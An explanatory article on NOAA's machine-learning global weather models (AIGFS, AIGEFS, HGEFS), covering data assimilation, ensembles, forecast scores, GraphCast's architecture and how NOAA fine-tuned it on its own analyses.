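# NOAA's operational machine-learning weather models: AIGFS, AIGEFS and HGEFS

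## What NOAA launched and how weather forecasts are made

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) is the US agency whose National Weather Service issues the country's public forecasts and warnings. On 17 December 2025 it launched three global forecasting systems that use machine learning, here meaning a neural network that predicts the next state of the atmosphere from patterns in past data (ForecastWatch, *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models*, 2026). The Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) makes a single global forecast. The Artificial Intelligence Global Ensemble Forecast System (AIGEFS) makes 31 forecasts for the same period, and the differences among them indicate how uncertain the outlook is. The Hybrid Global Ensemble Forecast System (HGEFS) combines those 31 forecasts with 31 from an older NOAA ensemble that solves the equations of physics,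 for a total of 62. All three systems forecast up to 16 days ahead.

The Environmental Modeling Center, which develops the Weather Service's computer models, built AIGFS with NOAA's research laboratories and the Earth Prediction Innovation Center, a NOAA programme that supplies shared software. Michaud (2026) credited all of them in *Service Change Notice 26-68*, which announced version 1.1 the following July. The developers started from GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind had trained, and trained it further on NOAA's data.

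In its announcement, published by Ocean News as *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, NOAA promised faster and more accurate forecasts using a fraction of the computing power. A 16-day AIGFS forecast takes about 40 minutes. NOAA reported that AIGFS outperforms its physics-based counterpart on many large-scale weather features and, at longer range, on the paths of tropical cyclones. It also reported that HGEFS outperforms both ensembles it draws on by most of the usual measures. However, NOAA said that the first version of AIGFS predicted the strength of tropical cyclones less accurately than the physics-based model, and that developers were still working on the range of outcomes AIGEFS produces.

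NOAA's announcement is inconsistent about AIGEFS. Near the top, NOAA credited it with extending forecast skill by 18 to 24 hours over the physics-based ensemble, but further down rated the two as comparable. Two months earlier, the developers, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), had claimed only comparable performance in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*. CBS News reported the 18-to-24-hour figure in *NOAA says its new AI-driven weather models improve forecast speed and accuracy*, but as a possible gain for the AI models in general. The claim of comparable performance seems safer to rely on.

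### From demonstration to daily service

The suite grew out of Project EAGLE (Experimental AI Global and Limited-area Ensemble forecast system), a joint effort of NOAA's research laboratories, the Earth Prediction Innovation Center and the Weather Service. *NOAA’s Project EAGLE to Accelerate AI Weather Prediction Advances*, by Frolov, Wang and colleagues, describes the project's aim as letting researchers try out AI models quickly and score them with the measures NOAA already trusts for its flagship physics-based models.

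Two demonstrations began in May 2025, according to NOAA's change log for the project. Global-EAGLE-Solo made one forecast from one starting state. Global-EAGLE-Ensemble made 31 forecasts, each from a slightly different starting state taken from NOAA's physics-based ensemble. Both ran twice a day, from midnight and noon UTC. Their grid had a point every quarter of a degree of latitude and longitude (about 28 km), or roughly a million points on each of 13 vertical levels. Seven months later, AIGFS and AIGEFS were operational, running four times a day on a grid with the same spacing.

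The National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), the part of the Weather Service that runs its computer models, maintains an official production suite. NCEP's *Operational Products*, a page from 2004, defines an operational product as one that belongs to that suite, or has approval to join it, and receives full institutional support.

Before a model becomes operational, its developers build, test and tune it, and then NCEP Central Operations installs it on the operational supercomputer. Under NOAA's *NCEP Production Suite (NPS) Implementation Standards*, the operations staff check that the package contains the changes the developers described and takes no more time or computing than they said it would. The model then runs on a schedule. NCEP Central Operations monitors the production suite around the clock, and NOAA's *WCOSS* page describes the primary and backup supercomputing systems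 that support it.

Airlines and emergency managers can plan around a service with this kind of support. For example, at about 21:15 UTC on 6 May 2026, a hardware fault on the supercomputer disrupted several model runs. Within half an hour, staff had rerun the affected jobs, and Kempisty (2026), in *Senior Duty Meteorologist NWS Administrative Message*, had told users to expect minor delays, including to NOAA's main global forecast.

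The output is also public. NOAA posts AIGFS files on an open server, and NSF Unidata, which distributes weather data to universities, carries all three systems. For the two ensembles, its feed contains the average of the members and their standard deviation, so users can see that the members' forecasts of a storm differ but can't see the individual forecasts.

NOAA kept its older models when it launched the new ones. Erica Grow Cei, a Weather Service spokesperson, told CBS News that the new systems are not meant to replace them, and NOAA has continued to develop conventional models. In April 2026, *Public Information Statement 26-29* (Yang, 2026) asked for public comment on a new version of NOAA's main physics-based model. On 3 November 2026, NOAA brought in the Rapid Refresh Forecast System, a regional model for North America with 3-kilometre grid cells and hourly updates. NOAA also still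 needs physics-based modelling because its machine-learning systems cannot start a forecast without it.

### From observations to a starting state

A physics-based model is a program that forecasts weather by solving equations for air motion, heat and moisture, step by step, on a grid. To start, it needs the wind, temperature, humidity and pressure at every grid point, but most of these values have not been measured. Ground stations and weather balloons are plentiful over some continents and scarce over the oceans. Satellites cover nearly everything, but they measure radiation, from which air temperature must be inferred.

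Data assimilation fills the gaps in the observations. It starts with a short forecast, typically six hours long, that the model made from its previous starting state, and corrects it towards the new observations. The result, called the analysis, is the best estimate of the atmosphere's state at one moment. *From observations to forecasts* (2026), published by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes how the centre does this with observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft.

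How large the correction should be depends on how far one trusts each ingredient. For a single temperature at a single place the rule is

$$x_a = x_b + K\,(y - x_b), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_o^2}$$

where $x_b$ is the short forecast, $y$ the observation, $x_a$ the analysis, and $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_o$ the typical errors of the forecast and the observation. Say the short forecast has 20 °C with a typical error of 2 °C, and a thermometer reads 23 °C with a typical error of 1 °C. Then $K = 4/(4+1) = 0.8$, and the analysis is $20 + 0.8 \times 3 = 22.4$ °C. It lands nearer the thermometer because the thermometer is more reliable. If the two errors are independent, the typical error of the analysis is about 0.9 °C, a little better than either ingredient alone.

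A forecasting centre has to do this for the whole globe at once. A common method searches for the state $x$ that minimises

$$J(x) = (x - x_b)^{T} B^{-1} (x - x_b) + (y - H(x))^{T} R^{-1} (y - H(x))$$

The first term grows as $x$ departs from the short forecast, and the second grows as $x$ departs from the observations. The matrices $B$ and $R$ hold the expected errors of the forecast and the observations, respectively. $B$ also describes how forecast errors at different places are correlated, so a pressure reading that differs from the forecast at one station can change the wind estimate 100 km away. The function $H$ converts a model state into the readings the instruments would have recorded, which makes it possible to use satellite measurements of radiation. With one variable and one direct reading, the value of $x$ that minimizes the sum is exactly the $x_a$ given by the formula above.

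NOAA's Global Data Assimilation System (GDAS) produces a global analysis every six hours. AIGFS starts from the same kind of analysis as NOAA's physics-based model, and AIGEFS uses the same set of varied starting states as the physics-based ensemble.

This dependence limits how early a forecast can be ready, because observations take time to arrive and the assimilation takes time to run, however fast the model is. NSF Unidata begins receiving AIGFS files three to four hours after the nominal start of a run, and the full set takes roughly forty minutes to come in. LuckGrib's *AI GFS*, a page from a weather-data vendor, shows the midnight run of 11 August 2026 ready for customers at 04:33 UTC. Most of that wait probably comes before the network starts computing, so a faster network would not remove it. HGEFS files start to arrive only after six to seven hours, presumably because HGEFS also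 needs the physics-based members.

NOAA's three systems still need the analysis. ECMWF's experimental AI-DOP (Direct Observation Prediction) project skips it and makes forecasts directly from observations.

### Stepping the equations forward

Starting from an analysis, a physics-based model calculates how fast every quantity is changing at every grid point, uses those rates to compute the values a short time later, and repeats the calculation from the new state.

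Take temperature alone. Suppose a wind of 10 metres per second blows from the west, and the air is 1 °C colder for every 100 km one travels westward. The wind then brings colder air to a fixed point at the rate

$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial t} = -u\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial x} = -10 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = -0.0001\ \text{°C per second}$$

with $u$ the wind speed and $x$ the distance eastward. In two minutes the point cools by 0.012 °C. The model adds the other influences, such as sunshine and the heat that condensing water releases, and updates the temperature. Meanwhile it has updated the wind in the same way, so the next step uses a slightly different $u$.

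The steps have to be short because air should not jump over grid cells in a single step. NOAA's main global model has a grid spacing of about 13 km. Air in a strong jet stream, moving at 100 metres per second, crosses that distance in 130 seconds. At two minutes a step, a 16-day forecast needs 11,520 steps, and calculating them all for the whole globe at every level takes up much of the computing.

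Some weather, such as a thunderstorm, may be only a few kilometres across, which is too small for the model's grid to represent the rising air directly. The model instead uses approximate formulas to estimate the storm's rain and heating from the average conditions in the grid cell. These approximations are a lasting source of error, separate from any error in the analysis. At chosen intervals, the model outputs fields such as temperature, wind and rain, which become the maps forecasters use.

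NOAA's model for all this is the Global Forecast System (GFS), which produces one global forecast from each analysis. NOAA compares AIGFS with its counterpart, the GFS.

### Why one forecast is not enough

Even a forecast made with perfect equations would go wrong in time, because the analysis is never exactly right and the atmosphere amplifies small differences. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used three simple equations to show how such differences can grow. Two runs from almost the same starting values eventually bore no resemblance to each other.

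A rough calculation shows how stubborn the problem is. Suppose errors double every two days. A starting error of 0.5 °C becomes 1 °C after two days, 2 °C after four and 4 °C after six. Now suppose that better satellites cut the starting error in half. The forecast reaches the same 4 °C error on day eight instead of day six. Twice the accuracy at the start has bought two days. (Real errors stop growing eventually, once the forecast is no better than a random day from the same season.)

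Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same period. NOAA's physics-based ensemble, the Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS), has 31 members, which start from slightly different states that are all plausible given the observations. If 20 of the 31 predict rain in a town on Saturday, a forecaster can put the chance at around 65%, provided the ensemble's past probabilities have matched how often it rained. The spread, or how much the members differ, should be small when the weather is predictable and large when it isn't. An ensemble whose members agree closely but are all wrong is worse than none, because it gives forecasters false confidence.

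A 31-member ensemble also requires 31 runs of the model. With physics-based models this takes a lot of computing power, so centres usually run the ensemble on a coarser grid than the single forecast.

### What the neural network does instead

A machine-learning model of the kind NOAA adopted still starts from the analysis but replaces the equations with a neural network. In training, the network receives a past state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. An algorithm compares the prediction with the analysis for that later time and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the difference. After many examples, the network can predict the next state in a single calculation. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next input. A 16-day forecast takes 64 six-hour steps, compared with 11,520 steps in the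 example above.

The network can learn physical laws, such as the conservation of air mass and the release of heat when water condenses, only from its training examples, so those examples matter a great deal. The most widely used collection is ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that ECMWF made by running decades of old observations through one fixed version of its assimilation system. An archive of everyday analyses is less consistent because a centre keeps upgrading its system, and each upgrade can shift the results slightly. NOAA's developers used ERA5 together with operational analyses from ECMWF and GDAS.

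Daryl Kleist, deputy director of the Environmental Modeling Center, told CBS News that much of the AI models' gain in skill comes from training on analyses. Those analyses already contain physics, since each began as a short forecast from a physics-based model. NOAA's networks therefore depend on physics-based models both in training and at the start of each day's forecast. If the analyses are systematically too warm over some ocean, the networks will tend to learn that error.

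A network of this kind also outputs only the quantities its developers trained it to produce. According to LuckGrib's page on AIGFS, the model lacks wind gusts, visibility, cloud cover and many other fields that GFS supplies. A pilot checking for fog would still need GFS.

### Two measures of error

NOAA's claims of better accuracy rest mostly on scores, and two of them appear very often. The invented figures below are enough to calculate both. They give the forecast temperature, the actual temperature and the normal temperature for the date at four places, all in °C.

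| Place | Forecast | Actual | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| C | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| D | 20 | 19 | 16 |

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the typical size of a miss, with extra weight on large ones:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2}$$

Here $f_i$ is the forecast at place $i$, $o_i$ is the actual value and $N$ is the number of places. The errors are 2, 0, −3 and 1. Their squares add up to 14, the average is 3.5, and the square root gives an RMSE of about 1.87 °C. A lower RMSE is better. The 3-degree error at C contributes 9 of the 14, so a model can improve its score a lot by avoiding its worst errors. On a global grid, the calculation also gives less weight to points near the poles because they are closer together there.

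Anomaly correlation measures whether the forecast has put the unusual weather in the right places. An anomaly is a departure from the normal value $c_i$:

$$\text{AC} = \frac{\sum (f_i - c_i)(o_i - c_i)}{\sqrt{\sum (f_i - c_i)^2 \, \sum (o_i - c_i)^2}}$$

The forecast anomalies are 3, 2, −3 and 4, and the actual ones are 1, 2, 0 and 3. Multiplying them in pairs and adding gives 3 + 4 + 0 + 12 = 19. The squares add up to 38 and 14, so the anomaly correlation is $19/\sqrt{38 \times 14}$, or about 0.82. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast with no relation to the real pattern scores around 0. (Some centres subtract the average anomaly first, which here would give 0.83.)

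Meteorologists often consider a forecast of the large-scale pattern no longer useful once its score falls below 0.6. Extra hours of skill can therefore be measured by how much later a new model's score falls to that threshold. If the old model reaches 0.6 after eight and a half days and the new one after nine and a half, the gain is 24 hours. NOAA reported a gain of 18 to 24 hours for AIGEFS, but its announcement does not specify the score, variable or threshold used.

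Both measures can fail to penalise a forecast that understates anomalies. In the four-place example, halving every forecast anomaly changes the forecast to 10.5, 14, 10.5 and 18 °C. The anomaly correlation stays the same, because it ignores the overall size of the anomalies, and the RMSE falls from 1.87 to 1.06 °C. Yet the forecast for the hottest place is now a degree too cool instead of a degree too warm. When a forecast is uncertain, moving it towards the average usually lowers the squared error. A network trained to minimise squared error will therefore drift towards the average too. This causes blurring, a loss of sharp detail that increases the further ahead the forecast goes.

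## How AIGFS computes a forecast

Each of the 64 steps in an AIGFS forecast is one pass through the same neural network.

The network's design comes from Google DeepMind. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with 37 vertical levels, and the company also released one with 13. NOAA's developers chose the 13-level version because it was more accurate, having been trained on more recent data, and needed less computing to train further. They kept its structure and its roughly 37 million weights, according to *GFS-Powered Machine Learning Weather Prediction* (Tabas, Wang and colleagues, 2025). That paper describes the experimental predecessor of AIGFS, but the National Weather Service's notice of version 1.1 lists only changes to the training, so AIGFS presumably has the same design.

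### The starting data

For a run that starts at noon UTC, the network needs two analyses, one for noon and one for 6 a.m. *Introduction*, NOAA's guide to AIGFS's predecessor, GraphCastGFS, specifies that both come from GDAS. A second analysis helps because one snapshot can't show whether a storm has been deepening or holding steady. Lam and colleagues found that two states worked better than one, and that a third didn't help enough to justify the extra memory.

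Each analysis uses the quarter-degree grid, which has 721 rows from pole to pole (180/0.25 + 1) and 1,440 columns around the globe (360/0.25), for a total of 1,038,240 points. The columns are 28 km apart at the equator and about 14 km apart at 60° latitude, and at each pole all 1,440 points are the same place. GDAS runs at about 13 km, so AIGFS starts from a coarser copy of the analysis than GFS does.

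At every grid point, the network handles 83 quantities:

| Where | Quantities | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 13 pressure levels | temperature, eastward wind, northward wind, vertical velocity, specific humidity, height of the level | 6 × 13 = 78 |
| At or near the surface | temperature at 2 m, eastward and northward wind at 10 m, sea-level pressure, precipitation over six hours | 5 |

Instead of fixed altitudes, meteorologists use pressure levels, which are surfaces where the air pressure is the same everywhere. According to GraphCastGFS's *Product*, the 13 levels are 1000, 925, 850, 700, 600, 500, 400, 300, 250, 200, 150, 100 and 50 hectopascals (hPa). The 1000 hPa level is close to sea level, 500 hPa is about 5.5 km up, and 50 hPa about 20 km. Specific humidity is the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air.

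The operational files match this list. The *AIGFS* guide for Herbie, a Python tool for downloading forecasts, shows the contents of the midnight run of 1 February 2026. The run's starting files held 78 pressure-level fields and four surface fields. Precipitation was missing, as expected for a six-hour total at hour zero. NCEP's listing for AIGEFS, which uses the same kind of network, includes precipitation as a fifth surface field at hour 12. One complete atmospheric state therefore contains 83 fields of 1,038,240 values each, or about 86 million numbers.

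For each grid point, the network also receives information that it doesn't have to predict, including the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, the time of day and the time of year. These are supplied for the two input times and the forecast time. The time of day and time of year are encoded as sines and cosines, so that 11:59 p.m. and midnight have nearly the same values. Five other numbers never change: the height of the ground, whether the point is land or sea, and three that encode latitude and longitude. In total, the network receives about 185 numbers for each grid point.

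AIGFS's variables do not include sea-surface temperature, soil moisture, snow cover or sea ice. The network can pick up their effects only indirectly, for instance from air temperature just above the ocean. If a storm churns up cold water during the forecast, AIGFS cannot directly represent the cooling of the sea surface.

NOAA's program first converts GDAS data to the units GraphCast uses, according to the Registry of Open Data on AWS entry *NOAA GraphCast Global Forecast System (GFS)*. Before calculating the forecast, the network rescales each quantity by subtracting its long-term average and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise, pressures of around 100,000 pascals would outweigh humidities of around 0.01.

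### Encoder: from the grid to a mesh

GraphCast's first stage, the encoder, moves the information from a latitude-longitude grid onto a mesh whose points, or nodes, are spread almost evenly over the globe. Doing the main calculation on the grid would be wasteful because so many of its points are close to the poles.

The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. Splitting every triangle into four and pushing the new corners out to the surface of the sphere gives a finer mesh. GraphCast does this six times, which produces 20 × 4⁶ = 81,920 triangles and 40,962 nodes. It also keeps the connections, or edges, from every earlier stage:

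| Times split | Nodes | Edges, counted in both directions | Typical edge length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 60 | 7,000 km |
| 1 | 42 | 240 | 3,750 km |
| 2 | 162 | 960 | 1,900 km |
| 3 | 642 | 3,840 | 960 km |
| 4 | 2,562 | 15,360 | 480 km |
| 5 | 10,242 | 61,440 | 240 km |
| 6 | 40,962 | 245,760 | 120 km |

The lengths are estimates from the number of nodes. The corners of each coarse mesh are also corners of all the finer ones, so the seven sets of edges, 327,660 edges in total, fit onto the same 40,962 nodes. A node added in the last split has six neighbours. The 12 original corners are hubs, each with five neighbours at every stage, or 35 in all.

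To fill the mesh, the encoder first turns the 185 or so numbers at each grid point into a list of 512. It does this with a small neural network of the form

$$f(z) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2, \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-a}}$$

Here $z$ is the list of inputs, and $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ contain weights set in training. The function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately, leaving large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushing large negative ones towards zero. Without $\sigma$, the two multiplications would reduce to one, and the network could represent only straight-line relationships.

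Each mesh node then combines information from the grid points within about 75 km, around 40 on average, into 512 numbers. The whole mesh holds about 21 million numbers, roughly a ninth as many as the input. No one assigns these numbers a meaning such as temperature or wind.

### Processor: passing messages

The second stage, the processor, works out how conditions in one place affect conditions in another. It does this in 16 rounds of message passing, in which each node receives information from its neighbours and updates its own numbers. For a node $r$, one round is

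$$m_{s\to r} = f\big(e_{s\to r},\, v_s,\, v_r\big)$$

$$v_r \leftarrow v_r + g\Big(v_r,\ \sum_{s} m_{s\to r}\Big)$$

The lists $v_s$ and $v_r$ each contain 512 numbers and belong to the sending node $s$ and the receiving node $r$. The list $e_{s\to r}$ belongs to the edge between them and initially encodes its length and direction. A small neural network, $f$, combines the three lists into a message, $m_{s\to r}$. The receiving node adds up the messages from all its neighbours, and a second small network, $g$, turns the total into a correction to $v_r$. The arrow means that the corrected $v_r$ replaces the old one. The message is also added to the edge's list.

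A simplified example shows how this can imitate physics. Suppose each node held only a temperature, $f$ returned a quarter of the difference between sender and receiver, and $g$ returned the sum of the messages. A node at 10 °C with neighbours at 6, 10 and 12 °C would receive messages of −1, 0 and +0.5. Adding their sum to its temperature would give 9.5 °C, much as if the air had mixed. The real lists can also include wind, and the edges include direction, so training can give an upwind neighbour more influence than a downwind one.

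GraphCast uses long edges because weather in one place can affect places far away within six hours. Air in a jet stream moving at 100 metres per second covers 2,160 km in that time, and pressure waves can travel faster than the wind. Sixteen rounds along 120-km edges would carry information only about 1,900 km. A physics-based model avoids this problem by taking very short time steps. GraphCast's long edges can carry information from one of the 12 hubs to the opposite side of the globe in three rounds.

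Lam and colleagues considered two other common designs. A convolutional network combines each point mainly with its near neighbours, which makes distant influences awkward to represent. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can compare every point with every other, but on this grid that would mean about a trillion pairs, far too many to hold in memory.

Each of the 16 rounds has its own weights. The processor has about 29 million of the model's 37 million weights, based on the sizes Lam and colleagues give for the small networks. Within a round, the same weights apply at every node, so any difference in how the network handles Kansas must come from its inputs, such as latitude and the height of the ground.

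### Decoder: a change to add to the present

The third stage, the decoder, returns the result to the latitude-longitude grid. Each grid point lies inside one of the mesh's smallest triangles and receives messages from its three corners. The decoder combines these messages with the 512 numbers kept for that point since the encoder stage, so details too fine for the 120-km mesh can still reach the forecast. A final small network converts the combined information into the forecast quantities.

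For temperature, wind and the rest of the atmospheric state, the decoder's output is the change over the next six hours. In the notation of Lam and colleagues, the update rule is

$$\hat{X}^{t+1} = X^t + \hat{Y}^t$$

where $X^t$ is the present state, $\hat{Y}^t$ is the predicted change and $\hat{X}^{t+1}$ is the state six hours later. The hats mark quantities that the network has estimated. The index $t$ counts six-hour steps.

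Suppose a town is at 15 °C, and temperatures there typically change by 3 °C, up or down, over six hours. If the network outputs −0.5 on its internal scale, the program multiplies by 3 to get −1.5 °C and forecasts 13.5 °C. An output of zero would mean no change, which is already a fair first guess for many quantities, so the network only has to learn the departures from it.

### Sixty-four steps

To go further, the program slides the pair of input states forward. Writing $G$ for the whole network, the first three steps are

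$$\hat{X}^{1} = G(X^{0}, X^{-1}), \qquad \hat{X}^{2} = G(\hat{X}^{1}, X^{0}), \qquad \hat{X}^{3} = G(\hat{X}^{2}, \hat{X}^{1})$$

In the noon run, $X^0$ is the noon analysis and $X^{-1}$ is the 6 a.m. analysis. The first step predicts the state at 6 p.m., and the second predicts the state at midnight. From the third step on, both input states are forecasts, and the only new information comes from the calendar and solar inputs.

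Lam and colleagues ran GraphCast for 40 steps, or ten days. A longer forecast only requires repeating the calculation, and NOAA extended its experimental version to 16 days in July 2024. However, that version was trained on forecasts of at most 14 steps, or three and a half days. The notice of version 1.1 refers to a "72-forecast lead time", which probably means 72 hours, or 12 steps. Most of a 16-day forecast therefore lies beyond the lead times covered in training.

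Each step adds a new error to those that the atmosphere is already amplifying. For a single typical error, a simple model of this is

$$\epsilon_{k+1} = a\,\epsilon_k + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \epsilon_k = a^k \epsilon_0 + b\,\frac{a^k - 1}{a - 1}$$

with $\epsilon_k$ the error after $k$ steps, $a$ the growth factor per step and $b$ the new error from each step. Take the earlier example, in which an error of 0.5 °C doubles every two days, or eight steps, so that $a = 2^{1/8} \approx 1.09$. After five days, or 20 steps, a perfect network would have let it grow to 2.8 °C. Now let each step add just 0.05 °C, too little for anyone to notice in a single six-hour forecast. The total comes to 5.4 °C.

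This assumes that the new errors all have the same sign. If their signs were random, they would largely cancel, and the error after five days would be about 2.9 °C. A consistent error, such as cooling the tropics slightly at every step, is therefore much more damaging than a random one of the same size.

Physics-based models have consistent faults too, and theirs build up over thousands of shorter steps.

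Tabas and colleagues tested AIGFS's predecessor on forecasts for 2023. For wind and several other fields, it was less accurate than GFS over the first two days and more accurate after that. They attribute part of the early shortfall to what they call initial shock. The network was trained mostly on European analyses, with less than two years of GDAS data, so the starting states differed slightly from most of its training data. They also suspect that training for longer lead times made short-range forecasts somewhat less accurate.

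Repetition can also reduce detail. If one step blurs a front, the next step starts from the blurred front and has no new observations to sharpen it. In NOAA's tests, AIGFS's predecessor put the main tropical rain belt in about the right place, but it forecast smoother rainfall than GFS did, especially five days ahead.

### The output compared with that of GFS

After the last step, the program converts the results back to NOAA's usual units and writes them to files. NCEP's *AI GFS Products* (2025) lists one pressure-level file and one surface file for every six hours from hour 0 to hour 384. Together, the files cover 65 times, including the starting state, and contain 5,394 global maps. NSF Unidata gives the size of a run as about 5.4 GB, or around 1 MB per map.

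NCEP's *Inventory of GFS Files on NOMADS* shows that GFS provides output every hour for the first five days and every three hours after that, for a total of 209 times. The six-hour gaps between AIGFS outputs can hide short-lived changes in the weather. In Denver in summer, AIGFS output falls at midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m., so the hottest part of the afternoon comes between two output times, and AIGFS has no separate field for the day's maximum temperature. A forecast of 30 mm of rain in six hours could mean steady rain throughout or a flash flood in the first hour.

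AIGFS also has less vertical detail than GFS. Since March 2021, GFS has used 127 layers reaching about 80 km up, while AIGFS has 13 levels and stops at about 20 km. Tabas and colleagues found that AIGFS's predecessor had larger errors than GFS near that upper limit, above the 100 hPa level. Training had given errors near the top almost no weight, so it did little to reduce them.

Users can calculate some of the missing quantities themselves. LuckGrib lists vorticity, the local spin of the air, among the fields that AIGFS lacks, but it follows directly from how the wind varies between grid points. Users can also calculate relative humidity at a pressure level from temperature and specific humidity. They cannot calculate simulated radar images, ocean waves, or the soil moisture and ozone listed on NOAA's older page *Global Forecast System (GFS)*, because these need information that the network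 never produces. Humidity at 2 metres, which a heat warning depends on, is also missing and has to be estimated from the levels above.

AIGFS also differs from GFS in how its fields relate to one another. Air can't vanish, so if winds carry it away from a place, other air must rise or sink to replace it. On the scale of this grid, conservation of air mass requires

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial v}{\partial y} + \frac{\partial \omega}{\partial p} = 0$$

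where $u$ and $v$ are the eastward and northward winds, $x$ and $y$ are distances in those directions, $p$ is pressure, and $\omega$ is the vertical velocity, measured as the change in a parcel's pressure per second. Suppose the winds in a layer 100 hPa thick are spreading apart at a rate of 0.00001 per second. Then $\omega$ must differ by 0.1 pascals per second between the top and bottom of the layer.

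GraphCast produces $u$, $v$ and $\omega$ as separate numbers, and nothing in the calculation forces them to satisfy the equation. Its original training did not penalize violations. The model can also produce slightly negative values for humidity or rainfall, which remain unless a later program removes them.

The network learns approximate versions of these rules because the analyses it trained on nearly obey them. The analyses aren't exact because each correction towards the observations can add or remove a little air or water. Wang and colleagues report that AIGFS keeps large-scale weather patterns physically meaningful, which is enough for reading a weather map. But if its horizontal and vertical winds don't match, someone using them to track wildfire smoke would need to adjust them first, because the mismatch can make a smoke model create or lose smoke.

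## How NOAA trained the model on its own data

GraphCast was trained on European analyses, but NOAA needed it to start from GDAS analyses. Two forecasting centres can analyse the same moment from nearly the same observations and get different results, because each starts from its own model's short forecast and makes its own estimate of how far to trust each instrument. The analyses agree closely where observations are plentiful. Elsewhere, each model's errors affect its analysis more, and some of the differences last for years.

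### Starting from an unfamiliar analysis

Suppose GDAS analyses are always 0.5 °C warmer than the European ones over some stretch of ocean, and that in the European data, unusually warm air there loses a tenth of its remaining excess every six hours. A network trained on the European data will treat the extra 0.5 °C as a brief warm spell and start cooling the air as soon as it receives a GDAS analysis. After one day, 0.5 × 0.9⁴ = 0.33 °C of the excess is left, and after five days only 0.06 °C. But the GDAS analyses for those days are still 0.5 °C warmer than the European ones, so compared with them the forecast is 0.17 °C too cold after one day and 0.44 °C too cold after five, even if the weather hasn't changed. The false warm spell can also cause other errors in the forecast, such as extra rain.

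NOAA's developers began with the unmodified GraphCast network. *GDAS-Powered Machine Learning Weather Prediction* (Tabas, Wang and colleagues, 2024) set out to compare GraphCast forecasts started from GDAS with those started from ERA5 and from HRES, the analyses that ECMWF uses for its high-resolution forecast. The first version of GraphCastGFS, the experimental forerunner of AIGFS, also ran Google DeepMind's weights unchanged. For the second version, NOAA trained the network further on its own data. NOAA's entry in the Registry of Open Data on AWS reports a significant gain in accuracy but gives no figures. The new data may not explain the whole gain, because NOAA had also lengthened the forecasts used in training from 12 steps to 14.

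In its launch announcement, NOAA said the extra training helped most when forecasts started from GFS's own initial conditions. That fits the idea that mismatched analyses were the problem. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) reports a similar result, with GraphCast outperforming the unmodified network after fine-tuning on just two years of Canadian analyses.

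### Three rounds of training

The experimental network went through three rounds of training, each on a smaller set of data that was closer to what it would meet in use:

| Trained by | Main data | Period | Analyses, at four a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | ERA5 | 1979–2017 | about 57,000 |
| Google DeepMind | HRES | 2016–2021 | about 8,800 |
| NOAA | GDAS | March 2021–August 2022 | about 2,100 |

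The last two rounds are fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on new data. The weights change in small steps, so the network keeps most of what it learned earlier. NOAA's 17 months of data contained only one northern winter, so a network with 37 million weights trained on those data alone could easily have learned patterns peculiar to that winter instead of ones that hold generally.

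Version 16 of GFS and its GDAS analyses date from March 2021. NOAA could not simply add older analyses, because they came from an earlier version of the system that had different systematic errors.

Rainfall needed separate treatment because an analysis does not include six-hour totals. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind filled this gap in the HRES data with rainfall from ERA5. Subich and Husain's team at Canada's environment ministry later retrained the same 13-level network to fix the blurring in its forecasts.

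### The design of NOAA's experiment

Tabas and colleagues had to write their own training program because Google DeepMind's was too closely tied to the company's internal systems to share. They cut the data into sequences of 16 consecutive states. The network received the first two states, always from GDAS, and forecast up to 14 more. The program compared those forecasts with target analyses and adjusted the weights after every 32 sequences.

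NOAA divided the data by date. It used analyses from 20 March 2021 to 1 September 2022 for training and the next four months for validation, which means checking during training that the network also does well on weather it wasn't trained on. Training stopped once the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, had not improved for 25 passes. NOAA kept all of 2023 for the final test, which compared 730 forecasts, started at midnight and noon each day, with GFS forecasts for the same times. The network's weights didn't depend on any data from 2023, so it couldn't score well by memorising the answers.

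They built two versions:

| | Fine-tuned version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Target analyses | GDAS, HRES and ERA5 | GDAS only |
| Length of practice forecasts | extended from 12 steps to 14 | 1 step at first, then up to 12 |
| Longest practice forecast | 84 hours | 72 hours |

In one caption, Frolov and colleagues describe the retrained version as trained "from scratch". However, Tabas and colleagues write that they started from Google DeepMind's weights for both training and fine-tuning. Their account is more detailed, and it seems more likely given how little GDAS data they had.

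The fine-tuning targets are also uncertain. Tabas and colleagues list all three sets of analyses, but only ERA5 appears in the caption to their graph of the training error and in the AWS entry for GraphCastGFS. Frolov and colleagues describe the weights as "effectively trained" on all three, but that description may include the two earlier rounds of training.

The choice of target matters because a network with GDAS inputs and ERA5 targets learns both to forecast the weather and to convert a NOAA analysis into a European one. In the ocean example, it would learn to remove the extra 0.5 °C in the first step. This may explain why, in tests by Tabas and colleagues, the fine-tuned version's 2-metre temperatures remained closer to ERA5 than to GDAS at longer lead times. Such a forecast could be good and still score worse when NOAA evaluates it against GDAS.

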